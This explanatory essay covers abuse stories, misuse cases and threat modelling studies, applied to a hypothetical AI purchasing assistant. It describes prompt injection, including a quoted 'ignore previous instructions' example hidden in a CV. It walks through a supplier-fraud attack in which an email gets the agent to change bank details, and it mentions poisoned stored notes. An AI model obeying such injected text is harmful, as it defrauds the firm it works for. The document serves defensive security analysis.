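# Abuse User Stories for AI Agents, and the Limits of the Attacker Persona

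## User stories, use cases and AI agents that use tools

An abuse user story describes an attack in one sentence: "As an attacker, I want to do X, so that harm Y follows." Developers write these stories while they are still deciding what a program should do, so that they can anticipate attacks. The form reverses the user story, a planning device from agile software development, in which teams build a program in short cycles and revise their plans after each one. Security engineers used this form long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, such as an email account or a payment system, often over many steps. Agents differ from earlier software in ways that affect how useful abuse user stories are.

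### Requirements, stories and use cases

Requirements elicitation is the work of finding out what a program must do before building it. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, describe it as seeking, uncovering, acquiring and elaborating requirements. They explain that engineers say "eliciting" rather than "collecting" because much of the work is discovery. People leave out what they do by habit. An experienced bookkeeper may explain how she pays an invoice without mentioning that she phones the supplier whenever its bank account number changes.

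No team can be sure that it has found every requirement, according to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering. The guide adds that teams are especially prone to overlook safety and security requirements. Zowghi and Coulin observe that elicitation often ends when time or money runs out, whether or not the list is complete. This is a problem for security because users will usually complain about a missing feature, while a missing defence may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

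A user story is one way to write down a requirement, usually in the form "As a [user], I want [capability], so that [benefit]." *Essential XP*, a 2001 article by the programmer Ron Jeffries, gives the standard account of how to use stories. Each one consists of a card, a conversation and a confirmation. The card has just enough text to remind everyone what the story is. The customer and the programmers work out the details in conversation. The confirmation is an acceptance test, an example that the customer chooses in advance and that the finished program has to pass.

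The SWEBOK guide illustrates the test with a cash machine. In the story, a bank customer wants to withdraw cash from the machine to avoid going to the bank. One test begins with a balance of $500, a valid card and enough cash in the machine. When the customer asks for $100, the machine should pay out $100, leave a balance of $400 and return the card. A second test begins with a balance of $50, and the machine should pay out nothing. The guide also calls for tests with a disabled card and with a machine that is short of cash. Tests like these remove most of the ambiguity from a story but, as the guide also points out, they do not make the set of stories complete, because somebody still has to think of each case.

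A use case is like a longer user story. It sets out, step by step, how a system and an actor interact to reach the actor's goal. Ivar Jacobson presented the idea in 1987, drawing on his experience at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. An actor is a role that someone or something outside the system plays, such as a customer, a bank clerk or another company's computer. The system boundary separates what the team is designing from the people and things that interact with it. The analyst chooses where to draw this boundary. In a model of a restaurant, for example, an analyst can treat the waiter as an actor who uses the restaurant's system, or as a part of the system that serves the guest, and the two models will describe different interactions.

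The SWEBOK guide gives a completed use case for reserving a flight. It lists a triggering event (a customer asks for a reservation), conditions that must hold beforehand, a guaranteed result, a normal course, alternative courses and exceptions, which include a declined card, an expired voucher and a voucher that does not exist. The use case treats the nonexistent voucher as a booking problem and has no field for the possibility that the customer made it up.

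### The vocabulary of threats

Security engineers have their own terms for that possibility. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary, defines an asset as anything that has value to an organisation. The *threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeatedly defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system. NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a source of threats could exploit or trigger. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system, such as a diagram, to highlight concerns about its security and privacy.

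In their manifesto, Braiterman and colleagues, a group of practitioners, reduce threat modelling to four questions: what a team is building, how that could go wrong, how to respond, and whether the answers were good enough. An abuse story is one way of answering the second question, but the manifesto warns against paying too much attention to adversaries. NIST's definitions also cover harm without an adversary. Any "circumstance or event" can be a threat, and several of its definitions of vulnerability include weaknesses that someone triggers by accident. An abuse story begins "As an attacker", so it leaves accidents out.

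### How an agent with tools works

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent as a purchasing assistant for routine buying. Text reaches the assistant through four input channels: messages from staff, email from suppliers, web pages it opens to compare products and prices, and notes it stored during earlier tasks. It has three tools that change something outside itself. It can send email, edit supplier records (which include bank account numbers), and pay invoices of up to 500 euros without approval. It has to ask the office manager to approve larger payments.

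Systems similar to this purchasing assistant were already in use in 2025. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) cites the US manufacturer Toro, whose AI system analyses tariff policy, commodity prices and other economic signals and recommends what to buy. At Toro an employee only has to accept the recommendation, while the purchasing assistant spends small sums without anyone's approval.

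The assistant consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program around it, which carries out the model's requests. *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*, an Ars Technica article from January 2026, describes the loop in which they work. The program first assembles a prompt from the user's request and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again.

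A run of the purchasing assistant might begin with the office manager writing, "Please deal with this week's invoices." The program puts that message in a prompt after the firm's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model requests the new supplier email, and the program pastes it into the prompt. The model then requests the supplier's record, which the program also adds. Next, the model requests a payment of 180 euros. The program makes the payment and adds a confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes a short report to the office manager. The model has no direct access to the bank account and only writes requests for the program to carry out.

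The prompt grows with each pass through the loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so fill its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. After a long task, the purchasing assistant's context may hold a few paragraphs from the firm and many pages from suppliers and websites.

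### Instructions and data in the same form

All of this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. An expert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label one passage as an instruction and another as a document, and train a model to give the first more weight. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as attempts to overlay the concepts of data and instructions on a technology that does not inherently distinguish them.

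The old telephone network had the same problem. It carried its control commands on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones into a phone could control the network. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that this ended only when AT&T redesigned its switches to send commands on a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Schneier considers SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command in what should be plain data, a problem of the same kind. Programmers can prevent it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for commands, and the NCSC's expert thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

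This makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places text in an agent's input so that the agent follows it as an instruction, although its operator never gave that instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, relays an example from the NCSC's warning in which a job applicant hides text in a CV instructing a recruiting system to ignore previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The system follows the hidden text instead of assessing the CV.

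Researchers divide these attacks by who supplies the text. Chhabra and colleagues explain that in direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's own user, such as a dishonest employee who messages the purchasing assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker owns or supplies outside material that the agent processes, such as a dishonest supplier's message to the same assistant. Chhabra and colleagues also count as prompt injection some cases with no attacker, in which a user's clumsy wording accidentally overrides the system's directions. From here on, "prompt injection" covers only deliberate attempts, since accidents raise a separate problem for a method that begins with an attacker.

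The stored notes deserve a little more suspicion than they seem to. They sit inside the system boundary and the assistant wrote them itself, but it may have based them on an email or a web page. A stranger's words can then come back weeks later looking like the assistant's own. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) argues more generally that memory can turn a passing attack into lasting control. It treats every interface where an agent receives or emits information as a trust boundary. On that view, the purchasing assistant has a boundary at each of its channels and tools, and drawing a single line around the whole system would hide most of them.

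### Agents in use in late 2026

The purchasing assistant is invented, but consumers can now buy an agent with the same combination of channels and tools. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then most users had needed a $100 plan. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's plan for large organisations, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. They will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), which will give each Dot another input channel.

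Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in August 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), which cites a call between Meta's chief executive and analysts. The figure does not show how many of them use Muse regularly or let it spend money. Even so, millions of people now have access to an agent of roughly this type, and few of them will have a security engineer to consider its security for them.

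### Two stories about one assistant

An ordinary user story for the purchasing assistant could read:

> As the office manager, I want the assistant to pay routine supplier invoices of up to 500 euros, so that suppliers get their money on time and I do not have to approve every small bill.

Its acceptance tests are easy to write. Given an invoice for 180 euros that matches an order from a known supplier, when the invoice arrives by email, then the assistant should pay 180 euros to the account number in that supplier's record. Given the same invoice but for 620 euros, the assistant should pay nothing and ask the office manager.

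An abuse story for the same assistant could read:

> As a fraudster posing as one of the firm's suppliers, I want the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with mine, so that the firm pays the supplier's invoices to me.

The fraudster cannot open the supplier records, but the assistant can, and it reads email from anyone who claims to be a supplier. Suppose the attempt works. The next genuine invoice, for 180 euros, matches an order, and the assistant pays it to the account number in the supplier's record. Both acceptance tests of the first story still pass. No further testing against that story would reveal the theft, because the office manager wanted prompt payment to the account on record and got it. The second story describes both the theft and the edit that made it possible.

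That is a good result for one sentence, but the case was easy. The fraudster is a familiar figure with an obvious motive, and fraud by a change of bank details is older than language models. The story also assumes that someone wants the harm, that this person is outside the system, and that the team can find out whether the assistant would make the edit. The assistant might send money to the wrong firm because it misread an honest email, in which case the story has no attacker to use as its subject. It might also refuse the fraudster's first email but comply with the tenth, which words the same request differently. What must be true of a system for the second story to be a good way to find attacks?

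## Abuse cases, misuse cases and abuse stories

The one-sentence abuse story, such as the fraudster's, borrows from two older and longer forms, the abuse case and the misuse case. Both came from people who already described software through use cases and wanted to describe attacks the same way. The two forms differ in how much they say about the attacker and where they record the attack.

### Abuse cases

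McDermott and Fox wrote *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999) for programmers who had to build secure products but were not security specialists. Specialists used mathematical models of security that most of these programmers could not follow, so McDermott and Fox offered abuse cases as a simpler aid. An abuse case specifies a type of complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that results in harm to the system, one of the actors or another stakeholder.

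An abuse case is complete only when actual harm results, whereas an ordinary use case is complete when it forms a whole transaction, such as a cash withdrawal. McDermott and Fox give the example of a session key, a temporary secret that protects one exchange of messages. If an attacker learns the key and does nothing with it, there is no abuse case yet, because no message has leaked and no stored data has changed. If the attacker then posts the key on a public website, there is one. This distinction is less clear than they suggest, since posting the key does not by itself expose a message either. Requiring harm is still useful because the writer has to follow each attack through to a harm the customer cares about, which McDermott and Fox want described in the customer's own terms.

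Suppose a stranger's email gets the purchasing assistant to reveal that it can pay up to 500 euros without approval. The disclosure alone is not an abuse case, but it becomes one if the stranger then sends a false invoice for 490 euros and the firm pays it.

Another rule limits how much power the writer can give the attacker. Someone who controls the whole machine can do almost any harm, so a team learns little from an abuse case that assumes such control from the start. McDermott and Fox ask for the smallest abuse of privilege that achieves the harm, and then for the range of greater privileges that an attacker might use instead. In their worked example, an intruder wants to read the exercises in a teaching lab that students reach over the internet, which could include attack tools. The range runs from briefly controlling one student's session to installing altered system software with an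 administrator's rights.

This rule gives an odd result for the purchasing assistant. The fraudster needs only an email address, because the firm deliberately gave the assistant all the privilege that the attack requires.

Use cases usually only name their actors, but McDermott and Fox describe each abusing actor's resources, skills and objectives. In the teaching lab example, the Script Kiddie works alone with other people's tools, spends about 24 hours on any one target and may want to steal, vandalise or show off. The Nazgul, named after Tolkien's Ringwraiths, works for an organisation with a budget, can design operating systems and cryptographic algorithms, and may spend 90 days on one attack. A third actor, the Malicious Student, wants to copy other students' work or tamper with the scores. McDermott and Fox keep this actor separate from the ordinary Student even when the same person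 plays both roles, partly because some customers dislike discussing threats from their own people. These descriptions are effectively attacker personas, and later researchers ran experiments on a related form, the persona non grata.

The details about the attacker matter when the team decides whether a defence is good enough. McDermott and Fox argued in 1999 that a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against the Script Kiddie but not against the Nazgul. They called this kind of argument a refutation of the abuse case. A team can also refute an abuse case by testing, and they suggest using testers with the same skills and resources as the attacker.

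An abuse case covers a family of attacks, because nobody knows at the start where the flaws will be. The intruder in the lab might reach the exercises through a file manager, a debugger, an editor or a command shell, and the writer can draw these routes as branches of a tree. Two password thefts that differ only in the command shell used would usually count as one abuse case. Deciding how many cases to write is largely a matter of experience, and McDermott and Fox advise caution before discarding one as unlikely. They describe their models as deliberately ambiguous and incomplete, which makes them easy to discuss with customers but unsuitable for systems that need a high degree of assurance.

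### Misuse cases

Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed the misuse case in 2000, and a year or so later they worked out how to write one down. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines it as the inverse of a use case, a function that the system should not allow. It is a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a particular stakeholder. The person who carries it out is a mis-actor, an actor the developers do not want the system to support.

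McDermott and Fox draw abuse cases with ordinary symbols on a separate diagram. Sindre and Opdahl put use and misuse cases on one diagram and invert the symbols for misuse, so they can draw lines between the two. In their example of an online shop, a crook can flood the system, steal card information or obtain a password. The crook can flood the system without breaking in, by using functions that the shop offers to everyone. One of the defences on the diagram is to block repeated registrations. Sindre and Opdahl consider it typical that attackers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions. The supplier fraud also works this way, since the firm wants its assistant to read email, edit supplier records and pay invoices.

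Most of their paper concerns a template for describing misuse in words. They adapted it from existing use case templates, changing the fields that made no sense for an attacker. In the template, the basic path is the usual course of the misuse, ending in success for the misuser. Capture points are the places where someone or something could prevent or detect the misuse. The worst case threat is the outcome if the misuse succeeds. The misuser profile records whatever the team knows about the misuser, such as whether the misuse needs an insider or great technical skill.

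They fill in these fields for "obtain password", in which a crook tries to get the shop operator's password. The crook is highly skilled and may be the administrator of a host computer. In the worst case, the crook keeps the operator's powers indefinitely and nobody finds out. The shop could lose sales and public confidence, and customers could lose their privacy or their credit card numbers. The template also lists the conditions the attack depends on. The system must have an operator account with extended powers, it must accept operator logins over the network, and the operator must actually log in that way. Listing these conditions is useful because removing any one of them would prevent the attack. For example, the attack is impossible if the operator can log in only at the machine itself.

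A short version for the supplier fraud could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Redirect supplier payments |
| Misuser profile | A fraudster posing as a supplier, who can write a convincing email and needs no account or technical skill |
| Basic path | The fraudster emails a new account number. The assistant edits the supplier's record. A genuine invoice arrives, and the assistant pays the fraudster. |
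| Assumption | The assistant can change bank details because of an email alone |
| Capture points | The office manager approves each change of bank details; the supplier complains about a missing payment |
| Worst case threat | The firm pays all of that supplier's invoices to the fraudster for months |

The first capture point would prevent the fraud, while the second would only detect it after money had been lost. Sindre and Opdahl recommend listing such options without choosing between them too early. A misuse case lets the team record the customer's requirement that the misuse not happen before making the design decision about how to stop it.

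If a convenient function allows a dangerous misuse, Sindre and Opdahl also include the cost of protection in the function's cost, and the team may decide to drop the function. The firm might find that letting the assistant edit bank details saves the office manager a few minutes a month but exposes every payment to fraud.

The simplicity of misuse cases is also a weakness, because anyone can write the name of an attack in an oval and call it a misuse case. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* (Dashti and Radomirović, 2018) calls the result an orphan if it doesn't use any of the system's own use cases. Its example is a political party's website where visitors can register with an email address. An analyst could list command injection, such as SQL injection, or the kidnapping of an administrator, but would learn nothing about this website in particular because both would threaten a great many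 others.

Examining the registration function itself reveals a better attack. The site refuses an address that someone has already registered, so an attacker can enter a politician's address and learn from the error message whether that politician is a member. Dashti and Radomirović think teams should still deal with command injection, but later, using the published lists of common flaws, and should spend the requirements stage on attacks that nobody has listed. By their test, "inject a prompt into the assistant" would be an orphan, while "redirect supplier payments" would not.

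### Moves and countermoves

The party's website can stop displaying the error by accepting every address and sending the result by email, so that only the owner of the address learns whether it was already registered. But an attacker can then make the site send a stranger unwanted mail by repeatedly entering the stranger's address. Dashti and Radomirović respond by limiting the number of messages to any one address, which makes the program more complicated.

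Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, compares this process to chess or Go, in which a player's best move is to anticipate the opponent's best move and block it. In his main example, a car's lawful driver plays White and a thief plays Black. The thief threatens to steal the car, so the driver needs a lock. The thief breaks in anyway and shorts the ignition, so the designers lock the transmission or require a digital code from the key, and a problem that began with mechanical parts now needs software. Alexander reduces the relations on the diagram to a simple rule that misuse cases threaten use cases and use cases mitigate misuse cases. Sindre and Opdahl originally labelled the relations "prevents" and "detects". Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation*, reports that they later adopted Alexander's terms, and approves of the softer "mitigates" because a countermeasure rarely removes a threat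 entirely.

Alexander dismisses the goal of neutralising every possible threat as wishful thinking. In his account, the designers stop adding defences when another would cost more than it is worth. Transmission locks cost money, so a manufacturer may not fit them to every model. Drivers also leave their keys in the ignition while they run into a shop, which defeats most of the earlier defences.

Teams usually brainstorm the attacker's moves, since a formal specification of the whole system takes more time than most projects have. The designers know the system best, but they share its unspoken assumptions, so it helps to have a security specialist question them. Claims about what users can't or won't do are worth questioning. A designer may say that users can't enter more than 50 characters because the web page stops them, but an attacker can bypass the page and send text straight to the server.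 At the small firm, somebody would probably say that suppliers can't edit their own records, but a supplier might get the assistant to edit them by emailing it.

### Abuser stories

Full templates did not suit agile teams, which distrust long documents. Johan Peeters adapted the abuse case to fit on a story card. His *Agile Security Requirements Engineering* defines abuser stories as brief, informal accounts of how attackers could abuse a system and endanger its stakeholders' assets.

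His example is a gambling website. In one user story, a player enters a stake and plays. The team soon notices that someone could play in another person's name, and can deal with this by adding a password to the story. But an attacker might also want to replace the random process that decides who wins. That attack doesn't fit in any player's story, so the team needs a separate card for it.

Agile customers score their user stories by business value to decide what to build first. Peeters scores abuser stories on the same scale, but as negative value, based on how much damage the attack could do and how likely it is to succeed. If the team expects an attack to wipe out the earnings from a feature, the abuser story's negative score should be as large as the user story's positive score. *Extending XP Practices to Support Security Requirements Engineering*, by Boström, Wäyrynen and colleagues,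 adds abuser stories to the agile method Extreme Programming and treats risk as roughly the probability of the threat multiplied by its consequence.

In an invented example, automatic payment saves the small firm 1,500 euros a year of the office manager's time. The supplier fraud would cost 6,000 euros, and the team estimates a one in four chance that it succeeds within a year. The expected loss is 0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500 euros, which cancels the saving, so the feature is worth nothing until the team addresses the fraud. The probability is the hardest figure to estimate because the team has little evidence for it.

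The scores also change over time. An attack can become easier after a technical breakthrough, or more attractive once rival systems are better protected. The team's own work can also raise a story's score, because an attacker who finds one route closed will try the next easiest. An abuser story has no score until the team has built the feature that makes the attack possible. Peeters wants each round of planning to include both the user stories that the team will build and the abuser stories that it will refute.

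Peeters advises writers to look for ideas by starting with the assets, since anything of value that someone could reach through the system is a target. Customers quickly name assets that are valuable in themselves, like the money in a player's account. Developers are more likely to think of assets that matter because the business depends on them, like the randomness of the game. Peeters therefore has customers and developers write abuser stories together, although customers normally write the stories in agile projects.

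Peeters then considers the attackers' resources, skills, motives and appetite for risk. Skills and resources are partly interchangeable, since an attacker with money can hire someone with skills. The history of an industry is usually a good guide to who attacks it and how. Peeters also includes people who hardly look like attackers, such as a secret gambler with no technical skill who, to avoid paying a debt, may deny ever having used the site. The customer's own staff also belong on the list, because most fraud happens with inside help.

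Refutation is the counterpart of the acceptance test. An abuser story is finished when the team has shown that the attack is impossible or at least implausible. The term goes back to McDermott and Fox. In *Abuse-Case-Based Assurance Arguments*, McDermott later expanded the idea into a method for arguing explicitly that a program is secure. He expected the method to give less assurance than traditional methods when a project has no security experts, but arguably more than considering security ad hoc. Peeters allows for some remaining risk, since no system is completely secure, and requires only that the refutation shows the risk is acceptable.

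Boström and colleagues add that abuser stories have to be specific so that a team can test them. In one of their stories, about an online negotiation system, a participant alters a competitor's proposal to make it look bad. A team can test for that, but not for whether a system will ever expose credit card information to an unauthorised person. The defence against a specific attack can still be general, and stop many others that nobody wrote down. Some attacks can be prevented without a new feature. To prevent a buffer overflow, in which too much input overwrites a program's memory, the team adds a rule to its coding standards and applies it everywhere.

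None of this provided much evidence that abuser stories work. Peeters had used them in several assignments but had not told management what they were for. Boström and colleagues tried their process on one student project.

### "As a malicious hacker, I want..."

Peeters prescribed no wording for abuser stories, and the negotiation story of Boström and colleagues begins "A participant could". The now familiar wording came from applying the standard user story format to attackers. *Abuser Story*, a post on the blog It's Delivery Thing, credits Mike Cohn, a well-known writer on agile methods, with the example "As a Malicious Hacker I want to steal credit card information", where the purpose is to make fraudulent charges. Neher (2013), in *Abuser Stories*, taught agile developers at a conference to use the same format to describe an enemy's intent and motivation. DZone, a website for programmers,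 describes abuser stories as lighter than abuse cases and written by the whole team, whereas security experts produce abuse cases during a review.

The blog post praises the form for making a threat feel real. A card that reads "Security" looks huge and abstract, and nobody is eager to pick it up. A card with a hacker on it is more likely to be picked, although the post says it would probably not often be chosen over a new feature. The post also points out that Cohn's example is far too big for one card.

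The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, prefers the term "evil user stories" and writes what the attacker "can" do instead of what they "want". In one example from OWASP's *Agile Software Development*, a hacker can send bad data in URLs to reach functions that should be off limits. *Cyber attack motives, part 2*, from the Finnish security company Nixu, calls OWASP's examples rather technical and generic. Dashti and Radomirović would call them orphans, because the same sentences could go into the plan for any website.

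Other writers turned the sentence into a prohibition. Oikarinen, in *Evil User Stories*, has the team list its important data and assets, then complete the phrase "An attacker should not be able to...". The countermeasures become acceptance criteria. Bouvet's *Misuse cases* keeps the first person and has an evil competitor declare, "I shall NOT be able to log in by brute-forcing passwords". This is close to Sindre and Opdahl's original idea of a function that the system should not allow, and it turns the attack directly into a requirement. But Oikarinen's phrase leaves out the attacker's purpose. For the purchasing assistant, "An attacker should not be able to change a supplier's bank details" is a sound rule, but a team reading it a year later may wonder who would try this and what they would gain. The "I want" wording helps people imagine an attack, while "should not be able to" helps them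 decide when they have finished dealing with it. SAFECode, an industry group, wrote its security stories for readers with the second need, namely architects, developers and testers, because end users never see this side of a system.

### What the three slots take for granted

The template "As an attacker, I want to do X, so that harm Y follows" has slots for an actor, an action and a harm. People who fill it in usually assume that the actor is outside the system, that the system will carry out the action mechanically, and that somebody wants the harm. The older definitions are broader than the template on some of these points.

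Abuse cases and misuse cases do not require a human attacker. McDermott and Fox allow both human and non-human actors. Alexander has a diagram in which the weather "intends" to make a car skid. He knows this is a figure of speech but recommends it because he thinks people evolved to be good at judging hostile intentions and can apply that skill to hazards such as ice and wet leaves. His other candidates for this treatment include human error, software bugs and interference on a phone line.

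The definitions don't all require intent, either. Sindre and Opdahl's misuser profile allows for accidental misuse, and Røstad quotes a later definition of theirs in which a misuser is an actor who initiates misuse cases "either intentionally or inadvertently". In these definitions, harm is a result, whether or not anyone intended it. The "so that" clause in the story template is narrower because it expresses a purpose. It can also make it unclear whose purpose is meant. Cohn's hacker wants to make fraudulent charges, and the cardholder's loss is a side effect. Usually the attacker's gain and the victim's loss are the same event, so the difference doesn't matter, but a writer who thinks only of gains will miss harms that benefit nobody. A later method based on anti-goals avoids this by starting with the harm.

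People use these methods as if the system behaved like a mechanism, although no source states that it must. In "obtain password", the attack works if certain conditions hold and fails if the team removes one of them. An intruder in the teaching lab either finds a flaw that grants more privilege or does not. On this view, the attacker acts with intent and the system responds in fixed ways, so a team that knows the responses can work out whether the attack succeeds. Refutation is easiest to understand in those terms. But a misuse case can also involve people inside the system. Sindre and Opdahl let the analyst draw the boundary around a whole business, including its staff, so the basic path can include an outsider deceiving a clerk. The same clerk may refuse one day and give in the next. The template can describe that attack, but it does not help the analyst judge how often the clerk will give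 in.

The remaining assumption is that the actor is outside the system, and here the definitions are as narrow as the template. McDermott and Fox define actors as entities outside the system, and say that abuse cases have the same kinds of external agents as use cases. In the later definition that Røstad quotes, a system performs the misuse while "interacting with misusers", so the misusers are still separate from the system. "Outside" refers to the system boundary, not the firm's. The Malicious Student has a valid account and a dishonest employee works inside the firm, but both act on the system from outside it. So do most of the insiders for whom Røstad added a separate symbol.

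A team can easily get around the other two assumptions by replacing "so that" with "with the result that" to cover accidents, and by writing down a guess at how often a clerk gives in. The position of the actor is harder to change, because every one of these forms describes an interaction between two parties. In the earlier example, where the purchasing assistant misreads an honest email, an analyst could call the supplier who sent it an inadvertent misuser. That would satisfy the definition, but it would direct the team's attention to the one party who did nothing wrong. If the assistant makes the same mistake while working through its own old notes, the first slot stays empty because there is no other party to name.

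## How many threats attacker-based methods find

Nobody seems to have tested how well the one-sentence abuse story helps people find harms, even those that do have an attacker. Researchers have tested two similar methods, attacker personas and misuse cases, mostly on students analysing small systems, and the students overlooked many threats.

### Measuring a systematic method

People who call a method systematic may mean that its users miss few threats, raise few false alarms, or all reach the same answer. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

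Coverage is the share of a reference list of threats that a method's users find. The false positive share is the share of their reported threats that do not threaten the system. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen set out to measure both, which they called completeness and correctness. They also counted valid threats per hour, because a team's time is limited. Agreement between teams is harder to define. One simple measure is the number of valid threats that both teams list, divided by the number of different valid threats on the two lists combined.

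Suppose specialists draw up a list of ten threats to the purchasing assistant. Three teams look for threats by imagining a fraudster who poses as a supplier. Each reports the same three: a change of bank details, a false invoice for less than 500 euros, and a second copy of an invoice the firm has already paid. Three other teams brainstorm freely, and each reports eight threats, only four of which are real. Any two of these teams share one real threat, no threat appears on all three lists, and together the teams find nine of the ten.

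| Measure | Fraudster persona | Free brainstorming |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by one team | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Coverage by three teams together | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| False positives | 0 of 3 (0%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Agreement between two teams | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

The persona teams agree perfectly and miss seven threats out of ten. Their agreement could easily mislead the firm, because a second team would produce the same list and seem to confirm it. Brainstorming looks far better only if the firm can pay for three teams. A small firm has at most one team, which would find four threats by brainstorming and devote half its effort to things that are not threats.

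All of these figures depend on the reference list. If the specialists forgot a threat, a team that finds it gets no credit for coverage, and the threat may even be counted as a false positive. The list also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a ruinous one.

### STRIDE, Security Cards and persona non grata

In 2015 and 2016 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared three methods in a study with more than 250 participants. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the participants as a mix of novices, returning practitioners and professionals. Three universities taught them the methods, according to *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a post Mead co-wrote for the institute's blog.

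STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented in 1999 and Microsoft later adopted. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system, then checks which kinds of threat apply to each element. In the version that Scandariato and colleagues used, the analyst considers two kinds of threat for each person or outside system, three for each data flow, three for each data store, and all six for each process. For each pairing of element and threat, the analyst then works through a tree of more specific threats.

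A simple diagram of the purchasing assistant might have four outside parties (staff, suppliers, websites and the bank), eight data flows, two data stores (the supplier records and the assistant's notes) and one process, the assistant itself. The analyst then has 8 + 24 + 6 + 6 = 44 combinations of element and threat type to consider before opening any of the threat trees. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, consider STRIDE's main problem to be that the number of threats can grow rapidly as a system becomes more complex.

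Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is closer to a brainstorming game. The deck has 42 cards about the human impact of an attack and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. Some are predictable, like money and malice, but others cover religion, curiosity or boredom, harm to the biosphere and "a future world". A team discussing the purchasing assistant might combine the motivation "access or convenience" with the resource "inside knowledge" and think of an employee who is tired of waiting for approval and asks a supplier to split a 900 euro order into two 450 euro invoices. A team thinking only of the fraudster would probably miss that employee.

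In persona non grata, a method from DePaul University, a team creates an attacker persona by describing the person's motivations, goals and skills, and then works out the misuse cases that this person could carry out. Mead's example is Mike, a former contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and knows the equipment and its radio protocols. The town turns him down for a job, and he wants revenge on both the town and his old employer. His misuse cases include stealing a control computer, switching off the alarms at the pumping stations and ordering the stations to release sewage into parks and rivers. Mead modelled Mike on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted over a similar attack in 2000.

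Persona non grata is the closest of the three methods to the abuse story. Mike's goals and misuse cases fit on a single card: "As a bitter former contractor, I want to send false commands to the pumping stations, so that sewage fills the parks and the public blames the town." But the method requires much more detail about the attacker than the card does, so its results are only a rough guide to how abuse stories would perform.

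### What the teams found

The teams worked on two small systems of a kind common in the US military, a drone system and an application for aircraft maintenance data. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to the other. The institute compared the teams' lists with the threat types that professionals had identified. Its results cover 13 teams for STRIDE, 23 for Security Cards and 17 for persona non grata.

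Teams using persona non grata reported few false positives and agreed with each other most, so a threat that one team found was likely to be on other teams' lists. They also found the narrowest range of threats, repeatedly identifying the same subset of types. The Software Engineering Institute's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* suggests that certain classes of threat may be hard to detect with persona non grata at all. If so, adding more teams would not help much, just as it did not help the persona teams in the invented example.

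Together, the Security Cards teams found almost every type of threat, but each team found only some of them, and results varied widely between teams. The teams also produced many false positives, though some of these may have been valid threats. Mead notes that threats missing from the professionals' list could be mistakes or "just unusual", and the cards are meant to help people find unusual threats.

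The STRIDE teams' results were inconsistent, which is more surprising because a checklist should lead different people to similar answers. Their findings seemed to depend more on the members' backgrounds than on the method. This is probably because the checklist only shows people where to look. A team using it would consider tampering with the supplier records, but someone would still have to realise that an email could cause it. The STRIDE teams did report few false positives.

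No method led the teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The Security Cards teams covered nearly the complete range only when the results of all 23 teams were combined. A development team that uses any of these methods once will probably miss more than half of the threats that a group of professionals would list.

*Cyber Threat Modeling* stresses that this was "just one study" and that its authors wanted it replicated before making strong claims. The study also compared the three methods only with each other. It had no group that worked without a method, so it cannot show how much a persona improves on unaided thinking.

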